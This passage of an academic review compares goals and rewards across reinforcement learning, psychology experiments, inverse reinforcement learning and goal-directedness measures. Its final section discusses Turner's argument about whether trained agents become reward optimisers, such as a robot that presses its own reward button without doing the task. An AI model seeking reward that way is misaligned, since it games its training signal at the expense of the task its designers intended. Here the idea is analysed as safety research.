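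Other findings fit less well. People often prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower, and Gershman attributes this to the positive prediction errors that come with rising value. But his equation doesn't imply this preference. With a discount factor of 0.9, payments of 1, 2 and 3 are worth 5.23, and payments of 3, 2 and 1 are worth 5.61. If the agent starts with the same estimate for both sequences, the falling one has the larger expected error. If both estimates are accurate, both expected errors are zero.

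The theory also relies on assumptions about what agents expect. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the test, which fits the theory because an optimist expects bad surprises. Pigeons preferred a 50% chance of food to certain food when coloured lights announced the outcome in advance, and Gershman explains this by assuming the pigeons were pessimistic. Without separate measurements of optimism, almost any result could fit the theory.

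### Agents that set their own tasks

Some working systems already choose goals. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Cédric Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. The agent picks a goal, acts, scores itself with that function and uses the results to improve. It may also update its goal descriptions, scoring function and rule for picking goals.

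A common rule is to pick goals of intermediate difficulty, but an agent can then waste its time on tasks that depend on luck. Measuring learning progress avoids this. One system that Colas and colleagues describe multiplies the absolute change in the success rate by the current failure rate:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 98% | 98% | 0 |
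| Guess a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Stack three blocks | 10% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Throw a ball into a bin | 90% | 70% | 0.06 |

The coin toss has intermediate difficulty, but the agent can't learn anything from it. The bin gets a positive score because the agent has got worse at it and may need more practice.

Agents can also learn how to score themselves. In DIAYN, the agent picks a numbered skill and acts, and a second network tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits. The agent receives more reward when the guess is easy, so its skills come to cover different parts of the environment. The survey, which covers work up to about 2021, classifies 27 systems. Of these, 21 used scoring functions that engineers had written, and only 6 learned their own. Most could pick goals only from the range of outcomes they had already experienced. The exception, IMAGINE, recombines phrases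 from goals it knows, much as someone who can "shake the ball" and "lift the cup" might try to "shake the cup".

Whether an agent sets its own goals can also depend on what one counts as part of the agent. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, begins each episode with a setting that balances the game's score against a bonus for exploring. Its designers treated this setting as part of the training procedure. Colas and colleagues show that the same program chooses its own goals if one counts the mechanism that picks the setting as part of the agent.

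### Self-persistence and the goals that serve it

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon argue that adding curiosity to an agent only swaps one human-designed objective for another. They look for the origin of goals in evolution instead. In their account, an organism's instrumental goals serve the terminal goal of self-persistence, which means surviving long enough to replicate. They suggest that a kind of evolution might also happen within a lifetime if patterns of brain activity are copied with variations and compete. Some of those patterns could represent reward functions, so an animal could evolve new goals as it learns.

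Hamidi and Deacon think reward fails at both levels. They argue that self-persistence violates completeness because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank against each other. This doesn't seem right, because completeness is a condition on one agent's preferences, and a grasshopper doesn't have to compare its life with that of a blade of grass. The grasshopper's goal, "survive long enough to replicate", is easy to write as a reward of 1 for replicating.

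At the level of instrumental goals, Hamidi and Deacon compare an animal's needs to constrained problems that break the independence axiom, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a budget. But those problems limit averages, whereas an animal that overheats once dies, even if its average temperature would have been safe. A reward of 1 for each moment alive captures this lethal limit. They are right that a single reward can't always express a budget on average risk, but they don't show that animals have such budgets.

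### What chooses the values?

Suppose an agent picks a goal because it values surprise. One can then ask why it values surprise, and if the answer is another value, the same question arises again. Hamidi and Deacon trace this regress from reward to set points and from set points to evolution. Evolution can't be the end of it, in their view, because natural selection needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. The accounts stop the regress in different places:

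| Account | What selects the goal | Where the explanation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | A designer's reward | The designer's wishes |
| Homeostatic reward | Distance from set points | Evolution, for bodily needs |
| Subjective functions | Expected prediction error | Gershman's formula |
| Self-generated goals | Difficulty, novelty or learning progress | The programmer's rule |
| Evolutionary account | What self-persistence requires | Thermodynamics |

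Amir and colleagues' proposal to choose goals by their telic-controllability also stops at a criterion that the theorist supplies.

Hamidi and Deacon trace goals back to a hypothetical chemical system in which one process makes catalysts and another assembles a container around them. Either process alone would use up what it needs to continue. When both run, the container keeps the catalysts close to one another, and the catalysts produce the material that repairs the container. The system thus maintains itself against the general tendency towards disorder without anyone giving it that goal. This may help to explain how things with goals came to exist, but it doesn't explain why a particular person wants to climb a mountain. Hamidi and Deacon accept that their minimal kind of agency isn't enough for a theory of human agency, and they haven't shown how such a process would arise in a brain.

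Defenders of reward can reply, with good reason, that in the theories with a fixed rule at the top, the rule is itself a reward function. Gershman's agent maximises a discounted sum of numbers, as in the standard model, with prediction errors in place of rewards. He concedes that one can always rewrite the two decision processes as one by enlarging the state. The enlarged state would have to include the current goal and everything the agent expects. In the corridor, those expectations are 25 estimates, one for each pair of cell and goal, but for an agent that stores its estimates in a neural network, the state could have to include millions of weights.

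The reply therefore preserves the reward hypothesis without making the two-level model redundant. Once Gershman's agent has chosen a goal, it can plan over the five cells and ignore the rest of the enlarged state. The model also predicts that the agent will lose interest in cell 5 after learning the way there, which a fixed reward for particular cells would not predict.

The reply is weaker if no highest goal stays fixed. Gershman mentions the decision to have a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding. If she judges her life by one standard before the birth and another afterwards, with no further standard for comparing the two, then no single reward function describes what she wants throughout. An observer could still build one from her whole history, but only after seeing how she changed. Her new goals would have a cause, such as caring for the child, but she would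 not have chosen them on the basis of a higher value. The regress would end there, because it arises only if an agent has to choose every goal on the basis of some further value.

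## Experiments on how people learn from goals

An experimenter can slightly change an animal's goals in under an hour by letting it eat its fill of a food it has learned to work for. Psychologists use such changes to test whether an animal acts to get an outcome or out of habit. More recent experiments change people's goals from one trial to the next and measure how well they adjust.

### Taking the value out of an outcome

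*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes the standard test, outcome devaluation. An animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less valuable while the lever is out of reach, for instance by pairing it with a toxin. When the animal gets the lever back, pressing it no longer brings food. If it did, the animal could simply learn from the devalued food that followed each press.

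If the animal now presses the lever less, it must be combining what it learned earlier about the lever with the food's current value to it. Researchers call this goal-directed action. If it presses as much as before, they call the behaviour a habit, which *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* defines as behaviour that an animal performs more automatically, without the goal in memory.

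Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting animals fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to fill up on either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. After limited training, they pressed less when they had filled up on the earned flavour. They had consumed about the same amount in both cases, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

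Animals often stop passing the test after long training. Anthony Dickinson argued in 1985 that this happens because the animal stops experiencing how changes in its pressing affect the food it gets, not because of the amount of practice. Consistent with this, habits also form after little training if the rates of pressing and reward are only weakly related. The same activity can therefore be a goal-directed action or a habit, depending on the training. Many later studies found that actions stayed goal-directed even after extensive training, which also suggests that repetition alone isn't enough to form a habit.

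An agent can pass the test without having goals in place of rewards. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* represents the experiment as a small reinforcement learning problem, in which pressing the lever and then entering the food tray brings a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, pressing is worth 0.9. Poison then changes the food's reward to −1. A model-free agent, which stores only the values of its actions, still has 0.9 on record for the lever and goes on pressing. A model-based agent also stores where each action leads, so it can recalculate the value as 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 and stop. (With a homeostatic reward, a full stomach would lower the food's reward without any poison.)

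The test distinguishes an agent that looks up an old value from one that works out a new value. Both agents maximise reward, and a reward-based agent with a model of its world works out the new value.

### When the goal changes from trial to trial

In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) built a human task that works like repeated devaluation. On each of 160 trials, participants chose between two buttons. Each button could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither, with probabilities that drifted over time. The instructions for each trial set the goal. When the goal was to seek reward, gold earned a point and black had no effect. When the goal was to avoid punishment, black cost a point and gold had no effect. After each choice, participants also saw what the other button would have produced.

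Suppose the left button currently brings gold 70% of the time and black 60% of the time, while the right button brings gold 40% of the time and black 20% of the time. An agent seeking gold should press left, which earns 0.7 points on average instead of 0.4. An agent avoiding black should press right, which loses 0.2 points on average instead of 0.6. A model-based agent learns all four probabilities and uses the two that matter for the current goal.

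Sharp and colleagues compared this strategy with two that require less computation. A model-free agent ignores the instructions and repeats whatever has recently earned points. An agent that perseverates learns the same four probabilities as the model-based agent but always seeks gold and avoids black at the same time. In the example, it scores the left button at 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and the right one at 0.2, so it presses right whatever the goal.

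The three strategies predict different reactions when the goal has just changed. Suppose the last button pressed produced a black circle:

| Goal on the last trial | Goal now | Model-based | Model-free | Perseverating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid black | Seek gold | Ignores the circle | Avoids the button | Avoids the button |
| Seek gold | Avoid black | Avoids the button | Ignores the circle | Avoids the button |

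Sharp and colleagues analysed 192 people, after excluding 56 who did not meet their performance criteria. All three strategies helped predict participants' choices. Perseveration was clear for punishment, with an estimated effect of 0.33, but the estimate for reward was only 0.11 and its interval included zero. Participants relied more on the model-based strategy when seeking reward than when avoiding punishment. They also used it more for seeking reward in the half of the experiment where that goal was more common, but made no such adjustment for avoiding punishment.

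Forgetting the goal is an unlikely explanation, because the value of each circle stayed on the screen while participants decided. Sharp and colleagues also point out that if losses simply mattered more to people than gains, both strategies should have been stronger for punishment, but the model-based strategy was stronger for reward.

Perseveration may save effort. In simulations, a fully model-based agent earned about 40% more than one that perseverated on both goals. An agent that perseverated only on punishment avoided as many losses as the model-based agent, though it collected less reward. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding losses would therefore give up little by perseverating on that goal.

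Sharp and colleagues also looked for a link with chronic worry. Worriers appeared to perseverate more on punishment when the analysis controlled for other symptoms and strategies (p = 0.04), but the result was not significant after a stricter correction for multiple tests (p = 0.08). The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is too weak to support a theory of worry.

The perseverating agent best fits the traditional picture of reward, because a single fixed reward function, +1 for gold and −1 for black, fully describes its goal. The participants partly behaved like this agent, but they also changed what they pursued when the instructions changed, which no fixed values for the two circles can reproduce.

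### Learning from an arbitrary image

The circles in that task were tied to points. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) tested whether people can learn from an outcome that has value only because someone has called it the goal.

Participants had to learn which of three keys was correct for each of six pictures. They saw each picture 12 times in a block of 72 trials. In two of the six blocks, a correct key produced "+1" and a wrong key produced "+0". In the other four, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled as the goal and the other as the non-goal. A correct key then produced the goal image, and a wrong key produced the non-goal image. Participants also had to "collect" every good outcome by pressing another key, which let Molinaro and Collins check whether and how quickly they had recognised it.

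The first experiment varied the number of image pairs in a block from one to four. Molinaro and Collins analysed data from 54 of the 67 participants. Even with a single pair, participants learned less accurately from images than from points, by between 3 and 10 percentage points. Accuracy declined as the number of pairs grew, and the fitted slope implies a further loss of about 11 percentage points between one pair and four.

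This decline is surprising because only one pair mattered on any trial, and it appeared on the screen at the start, so participants didn't need to remember the others. They also recognised the goal about as accurately with four pairs as with one, and about as accurately as they recognised points. They apparently knew that they had succeeded but learned less from it.

Molinaro and Collins explain this with working memory, the limited store that holds information for immediate use. On their account, holding a goal in mind and comparing it with the outcome uses capacity that a person also needs for learning which key goes with which picture. If the goals stay the same, the person can reduce them to a short rule, such as "the goal images are purple", and move this "compressed reward function" into long-term memory. Their example is a chess novice who first memorises particular winning positions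 and later replaces them with "control the centre".

### The same number of goals with a simpler rule

People might also have done worse with four pairs because they confused the images. The second experiment therefore kept the number of images constant and changed only how easily a rule could summarise them. Each block used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and fill, and four of them were goals.

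In the simple condition, one feature was enough to identify the goals. For example, all the filled figures might be goals. In the complex condition, participants needed all three features. The goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Knowing only that a figure is filled and orange would not show whether it is a goal, because the filled orange diamond is a goal and the filled orange circle is not.

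Seventy-one people completed the experiment, and Molinaro and Collins analysed the data from 51 of them. Participants learned more accurately with the simple rule, by somewhere between 3 and 13 percentage points, although nobody told them to look for a rule. Each goal figure appeared equally often in both conditions, so repetition can't explain the gain. The result resembles Ho and colleagues' finding that people planning a route through a maze attend only to the useful obstacles, except that here people simplified the outcomes.

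Participants were also much better at recognising goals under the simple rule, so they may have learned more because they made fewer mistakes about whether they had succeeded. Molinaro and Collins found no significant correlation between the differences in recognition and learning, but with 51 people the data are compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.4. Their analysis of single trials provides better evidence, because the advantage of the simple rule remained after they accounted for recognition errors on the previous appearance of the same picture. Misrecognition is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, as they conclude, though it may be part of it.

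### Ruling out simpler explanations

Molinaro and Collins ran four further experiments with the same basic task, two of which they had published before. In the preprint, which has the same title, Molinaro and Collins (2025) give the details:

| Experiment | People analysed | What changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | A new pair of images on every trial | 67% with goals, 80% with points |
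| 4 | 93 | The same pair throughout | 77% with goals, 80% with points |
| 5 | 51 | A familiar pair on 25%, 50% or 75% of trials | 64%, 61% and 66% |
| 6 | 51 | An image that was the goal half the time and the non-goal half the time | 55%, against 62% with consistent labels |

In the third experiment, people responded correctly to 95% of the image outcomes and 98% of the points, so occasional lapses are unlikely to explain the 13-percentage-point gap in learning. In the fourth, a stable goal helped enough that accuracy with goals and points no longer differed significantly by the end of a block. By then, participants had also come to like the goal image more than the other one.

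An image might gain value through repetition alone, as a coin does when it regularly buys food. The fifth experiment counts against this, because learning did not improve steadily as the familiar pair appeared more often, though a small effect could have gone undetected in a sample of 51. The sixth experiment tested the opposite possibility, that people read the label on each trial and assign the value without effort. If so, earlier labels should make no difference, but contradictory labels reduced accuracy.

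Together, the experiments are good evidence that people carry information about goals from trial to trial and that simple, stable goals are easier to learn from. The evidence for the mechanism is less direct. People who collected outcomes faster in one condition than in another tended to learn better in the faster condition, and Molinaro and Collins treat this speed as a sign that the rule has become automatic. They acknowledge that better learning could instead cause the speed, since someone who has learned the right keys expects the goal image and is ready for it. They do not yet have a formal model of how people form the rule or move it into long-term memory.

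The goals were also simple, and the experimenters assigned them, whereas Davidson and colleagues' participants invented their own games. The correct key always worked. Molinaro and Collins tested Berkeley undergraduates and say the results may not apply to less attentive people, whom their criteria excluded. They suggest testing goals that people set for themselves in more natural settings.

### The pleasure of picking the best option

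A goal can also affect value when nobody has stated one. Winning 1 dollar feels better when the alternative was nothing than when it was 10 dollars. In an earlier study, people first learned about pairs of symbols and then chose between symbols from different pairs. One symbol, the better of its pair, had a 75% chance of paying 1 point. Another, the worse of its pair, had a 25% chance of paying 10 points. The second was worth more on average (2.5 points versus 0.75), but the 800 participants chose it over the first only 42% of the time.

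A standard explanation is range adaptation, according to which people rescale each reward r by the lowest and highest rewards available in its context:

$$r' = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

A win of 1 in the first pair and a win of 10 in the second then both count as 1, so the symbols are worth 0.75 and 0.25. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose instead that people get an extra, internal reward for reaching the goal of picking the best available option. Their learner mixes this signal, g, with the reward from outside:

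$$r' = \omega g + (1-\omega)r$$

Here g is 1 if the person got the best available result and 0 otherwise, and ω is the weight of the goal. Suppose the points are scaled so that 10 counts as 1, and g is 1 whenever a symbol delivers its pair's top prize. With ω at 0.56, the study's average, a win of 1 point counts as 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.1, or about 0.60, and a win of 10 counts as 1. Multiplying by the chances of winning gives about 0.45 for the first symbol and 0.25 for the second, so a learner with this weight would choose the first, the same mistake the participants made. With ω at 0, it would correctly choose the second.

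Molinaro and Collins fitted both models to three existing data sets and to a new experiment. They also included rivals such as an ordinary reward learner and a rule of repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. The method estimates how much of each group a model accounts for:

| Data | People | Goal signal | Range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of 1 or 10 points | 800 | 34% | 19% |
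| Small and large gains and losses | 60 | 45% | 52% |
| Gains and losses, including 47 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder | 75 | 50% | 39% |
| New experiment | 50 | 83% | 9% |

The existing data favour the goal signal only modestly, and range adaptation was slightly ahead in one case. Molinaro and Collins could only simulate a further design because its data were not available, and the simulations agreed with the published pattern of choices. The weight on the goal was higher in versions of the first study where participants saw the results of both options, which makes sense if the signal depends on knowing whether one has picked the best option.

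The new experiment used two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points, to distinguish between the models. All three symbols in a set sometimes appeared together, but in other trials the first set's middle symbol appeared only with the low one, and the second set's middle symbol appeared only with the high one. Range adaptation gives both middle symbols the same value, (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. If people value reaching a goal, they should prefer the first set's middle symbol, because it was more often the best option available.

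They did, picking it in 76% of direct comparisons. They also estimated its value at about 56 points and the other's at 39, although both averaged 50. Molinaro and Collins registered these predictions in advance and found the same pattern in a second sample of 55 people.

Range adaptation could still explain the preference if people treated each pair as a separate context. A control study with 50 people kept the unavailable symbol and its result on the screen, and the preference remained, which makes this explanation less likely. An explanation based on rank is harder to rule out. Across all the results that participants saw, the first middle symbol outranked 60 of the 100 other results in its set, while the second outranked only 40. Someone who values a result by its rank would therefore also prefer the first. Molinaro and Collins mention a model of this kind but leave the comparison to future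 work. They also assumed that everyone wanted the best available option and did not measure anyone's goal.

### Where the goal enters the models

These experiments count strongly against the idea that an outcome has a fixed value. The same abstract image can be a success on one trial and a failure on the next, and people learn from it either way. But the experiments don't test whether people can learn without a scalar signal, and several of the models convert the goal into such a signal.

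In the 2026 study, Molinaro and Collins describe learning from goals as building a reward function. In their computational models, the value Q of a key for a given picture changes after each outcome by

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

where r is the reward and α the learning rate. The best explanation for the difference between goals and points was a difference in α. Suppose α is 0.3 with points and 0.15 with goal images. A correct key that starts at one third then rises to about 0.53 after one success with points, but only to about 0.43 with an image. The goal image teaches the same lesson more slowly. In the 2023 study, the goal signal is a number from the start, and the model adds it to another number before learning.

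Sharp and colleagues' model-based learner is a partial exception. Even while gold is worth nothing, it can learn how often a button brings gold, so this part of its learning needs no reward. The current goal matters when the learner converts these probabilities into expected points to make a choice.

A defender of reward can therefore include the current goal in the state, as goal-conditioned agents do, and use one reward function for every trial. This fits people's choices, but it gives no reason to expect what Molinaro and Collins found, which is that people learned less as the number of goal images increased. A computer's reward function is as reliable with four images as with one. A model of human learning needs to include the work of recognising success, whether or not the result is called a reward.

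The experiments provide no evidence about goals that rewards can't express, because success on a trial always meant getting a particular image or more points.

### Writing goals and rewards by hand

People may also find it easier to state a task in one form than the other. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared goals and rewards in *Goals vs. Rewards*, with participants who were mostly new to AI. The tasks involved a robot that moves a suitcase, a robot that stacks blocks and a self-driving car that picks up a passenger. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions.

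Fifteen participants watched videos of a machine and tried to write instructions that would reproduce its behaviour. To state a goal, they selected the facts that should be true at the end. To state a reward, they filled in a grid of scores for taking each action while each fact was true. Each participant completed three tasks, giving 45 goals and 45 rewards in total. 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards.

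The scoring somewhat favoured rewards. A reward counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was one of several equally good options, while a goal with a missing fact counted as wrong. But excluding the ambiguous rewards only lowers the success rate for rewards to 38%. The gap arose mainly because people included facts in their goals that had been true earlier in the video but not at the end. For example, they would select "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve.

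Rani and colleagues then changed the videos to highlight facts as they became false. Five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right, a difference of one answer in 15. In another version, 15 people stated the suitcase task with scores for facts but not actions, and the success rate was 67% for both goals and rewards. The original advantage of rewards therefore seems to depend on how the tasks were presented.

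A separate group of 15 read instructions and chose which of three videos matched. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, and neither their reported effort nor the time they took differed significantly. The participants who wrote instructions rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and they took about 80% longer to write rewards. In both groups, 87% found goals easier.

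Rani and colleagues conclude that people without expertise are about equally capable with goals and rewards. The results don't quite establish this, since samples this small could easily miss a substantial difference in either direction, but they do undermine the common assumption that goals are obviously easier to get right. Rani and colleagues call the findings preliminary because nothing in the tasks was random and participants could take in every fact at once. A reward grid with seven facts and five actions has only 35 cells, while one with 50 facts and 20 actions would have 1,000.

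The goals in this study were target states, but many participants seem to have wanted to describe a sequence in which the robot first holds the suitcase and later puts it down. Some answers that failed as target states might therefore have been correct in temporal logic.

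## Inferring what an agent is after from what it does

Participants in Rani and colleagues' study had to work out from a video what a machine was aiming at, and many got it wrong. Anyone who wants to predict or help another agent faces a similar task. Inferring a reward function is attractive because, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out, it describes preferences compactly and another agent can reuse it. But too many reward functions fit the same observed behaviour.

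### Every behaviour fits some reward

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh make a chosen policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. This works for any policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. A reward of 0 at every step makes every policy optimal, because every policy then has a return of 0.

Finding a reward that fits an agent's behaviour is therefore no evidence for the reward-based model. The 1-or-0 reward is a copy of the policy. An observer who has seen an agent step forward in cells 2 and 3 of the five-cell corridor can fill in the rewards for those cells, but can't fill in the rewards for cell 4 until the agent acts there. Goals in the broad sense have the same weakness, since we can say that any agent prefers the histories it produces. Goals in the narrow sense do exclude some behaviour. For example, no single target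 state explains an agent that paces between cells 2 and 4 for ever.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, study how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They describe all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, then give three algorithms for inferring one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) say in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the first methods chose the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. This eliminates the constant reward, whose margin is zero, but it does so by adding a preference among rewards that all fit the behaviour.

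Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying a reward by five, or adding the same amount to every step of an endless run, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Other ambiguity disappears when the observer sees the agent in more environments. Suppose one agent gets a reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, while another gets 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in cells 1 to 5. Both walk to cell 5 and wait. If someone locks the door between cells 4 and 5, the second agent will go to cell 4, and the first will have no reason to go anywhere. Seeing more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by shaping, which Martin includes in a lecture's list of ambiguities. If the reward may depend on the next state, adding a potential-based bonus never changes the best policy in any environment.

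An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goals than a perfect one, as long as the observer knows how its mistakes arise. A common assumption is that the probability of an action is proportional to e to the power of its value. Under this assumption, an agent that steps forward 80% of the time and back 20% of the time values stepping forward log 4, or about 1.39, more than stepping back. A perfect agent would always step forward, which would reveal only that forward is better. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a model of this kind, in which the agent also gains from being unpredictable, to resolve part of the ambiguity about what an agent is after.

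### When the agent may be irrational

People make systematic mistakes, such as discounting the future inconsistently, forgetting things and holding false beliefs. An observer who assumes these errors are random will misread people's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore model an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

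For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward. Watching the agent therefore can't rule out any reward. Watching it in more environments may not help, because the planner may have different biases in each.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but some very simple explanations are absurd. Consider a beginner who keeps losing at chess:

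| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and makes these moves | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she makes, 0 for others | She wants to make exactly these moves |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she makes, 0 for others | She always does what she likes least |

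Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the sensible explanation, that she wants to win and plays badly, takes a million bits. Running its planner on its reward produces her policy, so a program for the policy needs only slightly more than a million bits. Each explanation in the table adds a line or two to that program, so none can be much longer than the sensible one, and they may well be shorter. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation of about the same length, in which she wants to lose but pursues the opposite of what she wants.

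These results hold for any programming language in which the necessary operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They point out that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of that difference.

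All these explanations predict the same moves, so any of them will do for predicting what the beginner plays. But someone who wants to help her needs to know whether she would welcome a lesson, and the explanations differ on that. People usually agree about such cases, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about which aims and errors are plausible, in addition to a preference for simplicity. This seems right, and it applies equally to goals. If we replaced the rewards in the table with target states, a planner that ignored its target would still fit every game.

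### Inverse planning with two candidate goals

One way to make progress is to state the assumptions at the start. In inverse planning, the observer lists some candidate goals, works out how a fairly rational agent would pursue each and compares these predictions with what the agent does. In 2009, the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand one another's actions in this way. They found that models of this kind closely matched people's judgements about where an animated figure was heading. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

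$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) \propto P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

Here P(g) is the probability the observer assigns to goal g before seeing the actions, and the product is the probability of the observed actions if g is the goal.

Suppose an agent in the corridor starts in cell 2 and wants to reach either cell 1 or cell 5. The observer considers these goals equally likely and assumes the agent steps towards its goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The agent then takes two steps towards cell 5. Each step is four times as likely if the goal is cell 5, so the odds in favour of cell 5 rise from 1:1 to 4:1 and then to 16:1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. The observer can also predict that the next step will be towards cell 5 with probability (16 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/17, or about 76%.

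The observer learned this much from two steps only because there were just two candidates. Suppose the candidates are instead the 1-or-0 rewards that copy a policy. There are eight ways of choosing between forward and back in cells 2, 3 and 4, and each has its own reward. If all eight are equally likely and the agent always maximises its reward, the two steps eliminate six of them. The remaining two both fit the observed steps perfectly, but one rewards going forward in cell 4 and the other rewards going back, so they don't help predict the next step, which still has a 50% chance of being forward.

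A reward-based observer can also restrict the candidates, by considering only a reward for being in cell 1 and a reward for being in cell 5. The numbers would then be the same as with goals, so calling the candidates goals makes no difference to the inference. A target state helps because it is a compact hypothesis that predicts what the agent will do in many cells, including ones it hasn't visited yet.

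The restriction can mislead the observer when the agent's true aim isn't on the list. Suppose the agent is a guard that paces between cells 2 and 4. After the guard's first two steps, the observer is 94% sure that it wants cell 5. After two steps back, the odds return to 1 to 1, and the pattern repeats. The observer may conclude that the guard is indecisive, although it is following its real aim perfectly.

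An observer can detect this mistake from the probability of the record under each goal, though not from the ratio of the two probabilities. A full round has a probability of 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.0256 under either goal, while an agent that tossed a coin before each step would produce it with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. After ten rounds, the record is about 7,500 times more probable under coin-tossing than under either goal. An observer who includes random behaviour among the candidates will notice that something is wrong, even without thinking of pacing.

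### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this comparison with chance into a measure. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. For a given utility function, they consider agents of every level of competence, from random to perfect. At each level they take the most random policy with that expected utility, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then

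$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t) - \log\tfrac{1}{m}\Big)\Big]$$

where π_β is the predicted policy at competence β and m is the number of actions. The score is how much better the best such prediction does than a random guess.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, and an agent can't score above zero for an outcome it can't influence.

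If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the method looks for the best-fitting one in a chosen class. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method with known and unknown utility functions on a small grid with a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. In another test, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction. The score for the true reward fell, since more policies would now do well by chance. The score for an unknown utility stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the wider goal it had been optimising.

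The 1-or-0 reward reappears if the utility may depend on the agent's actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer restrict what the utility depends on, for example to states alone. The score depends heavily on this choice, and a low one may mean only that the observer measured the wrong things, so they treat it as evidence about goal-directedness. They also warn that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a single early action sends them to different parts of the environment.

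### Training reward and learned goal

An engineer who trained an agent might seem to have no need of any of this, since she wrote its reward function. But a training signal needn't describe what the trained agent wants. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that people routinely confuse the two. The distinction is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy after each action:

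$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The return G determines how much the update increases the probability of the action taken in that state. The policy takes only the state as input and doesn't need to represent the reward. Once training ends, removing the reward doesn't change what the agent does.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, and those were about rubbish. Turner sees no reason for the robot to start pressing the button if it later finds out about it.

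Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't show reward is their goal, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but they didn't come to value that above everything else.

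This reply shows only that selection doesn't guarantee a reward optimiser, not that one is unlikely. Red objects and rubbish coincide with reward in only some tasks, whereas reward itself is common to all of them. Turner acknowledges that training on tasks as different as mazes and sonnets might strengthen reward-seeking, and that an agent that pressed the button early in training would learn to press it again. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. Some critics think this leaves out the agents that matter most, including people.

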